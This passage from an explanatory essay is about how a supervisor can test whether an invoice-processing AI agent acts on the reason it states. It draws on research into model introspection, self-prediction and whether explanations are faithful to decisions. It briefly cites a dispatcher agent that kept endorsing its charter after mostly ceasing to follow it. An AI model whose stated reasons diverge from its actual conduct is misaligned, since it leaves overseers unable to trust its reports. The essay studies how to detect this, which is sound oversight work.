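- In the original experiment, a fresh copy trained to describe the changed model was right 78.5 per cent of the time, less often than the changed model was about itself. The new behaviour hadn't simply become easier to describe.

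For the invoice agent, the equivalent question would be "If this invoice had a purchase order, would you still hold it?" This is a divergence test that asks the agent what it would do instead of running it. An agent that had learned the surface rule and could describe itself accurately would answer yes, and the supervisor would know something was wrong. For a single invoice, though, attaching a purchase order and running the agent again is safer. Asking the agent would be more useful for tasks that take hours to repeat.

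Guo and colleagues trained each model on one type of cue and a fixed form of question, so somebody still had to suspect the right feature to ask about it. An agent trained this way might answer correctly about purchase orders but never mention that it holds scanned invoices. The effect also disappeared when training did not keep the model's behaviour close to the original.

Researchers disagree about whether a model that describes itself correctly is observing its own workings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which Claude models detected that researchers had altered their internal activity. Only the trials with alterations were unusual, so the models might have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any internal tampering, and four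 open models often reported tampering there too. But *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have information about their own behaviour that an outside observer couldn't infer. A supervisor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a correct prediction is useful however the agent makes it.

### Reading the rule back to the teacher

Before it makes a mistake, an agent can also state the rule it has inferred. After the held invoice, it might write, "You seem to want me to hold invoices from new suppliers, but the missing order could also be the reason." The supervisor, who may have thought the reason was obvious, learns that it wasn't and can choose a next example where only one of the two reasons applies.

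In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), 30 people each taught a computer program a rule for sorting cards into two bins. A rule might use colour, with red cards in one bin, blue in the other and green in either. The cards also differed in shape, number and fill. The researchers expected teachers to keep placing red and blue cards and to neglect the cards that would show the rule didn't depend on shape or fill. Supervisors who correct invoices as they arrive have a similar problem, because those invoices may not rule out other reasons for the corrections.

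All three programs in the study reported their beliefs to the teacher, with statements such as "I think the Class is Shape." One program also estimated what the teacher thought it knew. When this estimate differed from what the program actually knew, it named the feature the teacher seemed to be teaching and an alternative that was still possible. The two comparison programs sometimes gave a second ordinary statement instead, one when the first program would have given this extra message and the other at random.

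After these longer messages, people chose significantly more informative cards for the program that addressed their mistaken belief than for the other two. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others. They needed fewer cards than with one of the comparison programs, but the overall difference among the three wasn't statistically significant, and the lessons took about as long with each program. Many participants noticed no difference between the programs.

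Every program in the study stated a rule, so the study shows the benefit of addressing a teacher's mistaken belief, not the benefit of stating a rule. Reading back a rule was also easy in this setting, because the teachers knew the rule exactly and the program's statements came directly from the probabilities it used. A language model's statement may not match how it decides, and a supervisor may approve a plausible rule that isn't their own, since experts' accounts of themselves can be unreliable. When the agent states a rule, it should therefore add a specific case: "So I would pay this new supplier, who has an order. Is that right?" The supervisor can then respond by deciding that case.

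### Reciting a reason, acting on it and being moved by it

Asking an agent for a reason is enough to show whether it can recite one, but the answer reveals little about its decisions. For example, Baines and colleagues' dispatcher kept endorsing its charter after it had mostly stopped following the charter.

A divergence test shows whether an agent acts on a reason, but not what produces the behavior. For example, a separate checker may be blocking every payment that lacks an order.

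An agent is moved by a reason when the consideration itself produces its decision. Suppose the company tells the agent that suppliers have been forging purchase orders, but gives no new instructions. An agent moved by the need for authorisation should start asking for other proof that somebody approved the spending, whereas an agent that only looks for an order will keep paying. The invoices are the same as before the warning, and only the reliability of a purchase order as evidence of authorisation has changed.

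Guo and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside a model. They copied internal activity from one prompt into another and measured how this affected the model's answer and its explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the safeguard on its behaviour. This suggests that the decision and the explanation share some processing. The pattern was less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint, where the correlation appeared in only one of two directions.

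Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, suppress the internal concepts that a model's reasoning shares with its direct answer, and measure how far the probability of that answer falls. They argue that finding the same concepts in both places isn't enough without this intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related point that a description of a model's internal state can contain enough information to reconstruct the state and still be false about what the state does. Similarly, "new supplier" might be enough to reconstruct every past hold without being the reason for any of them.

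None of these experiments was done on an agent that had learned its reason from an expert's corrections. Most companies couldn't run them, because they rent their models and can't alter the models' internal activity. But they can change the invoice, or the facts that make a purchase order matter, and see whether the agent changes its decision.
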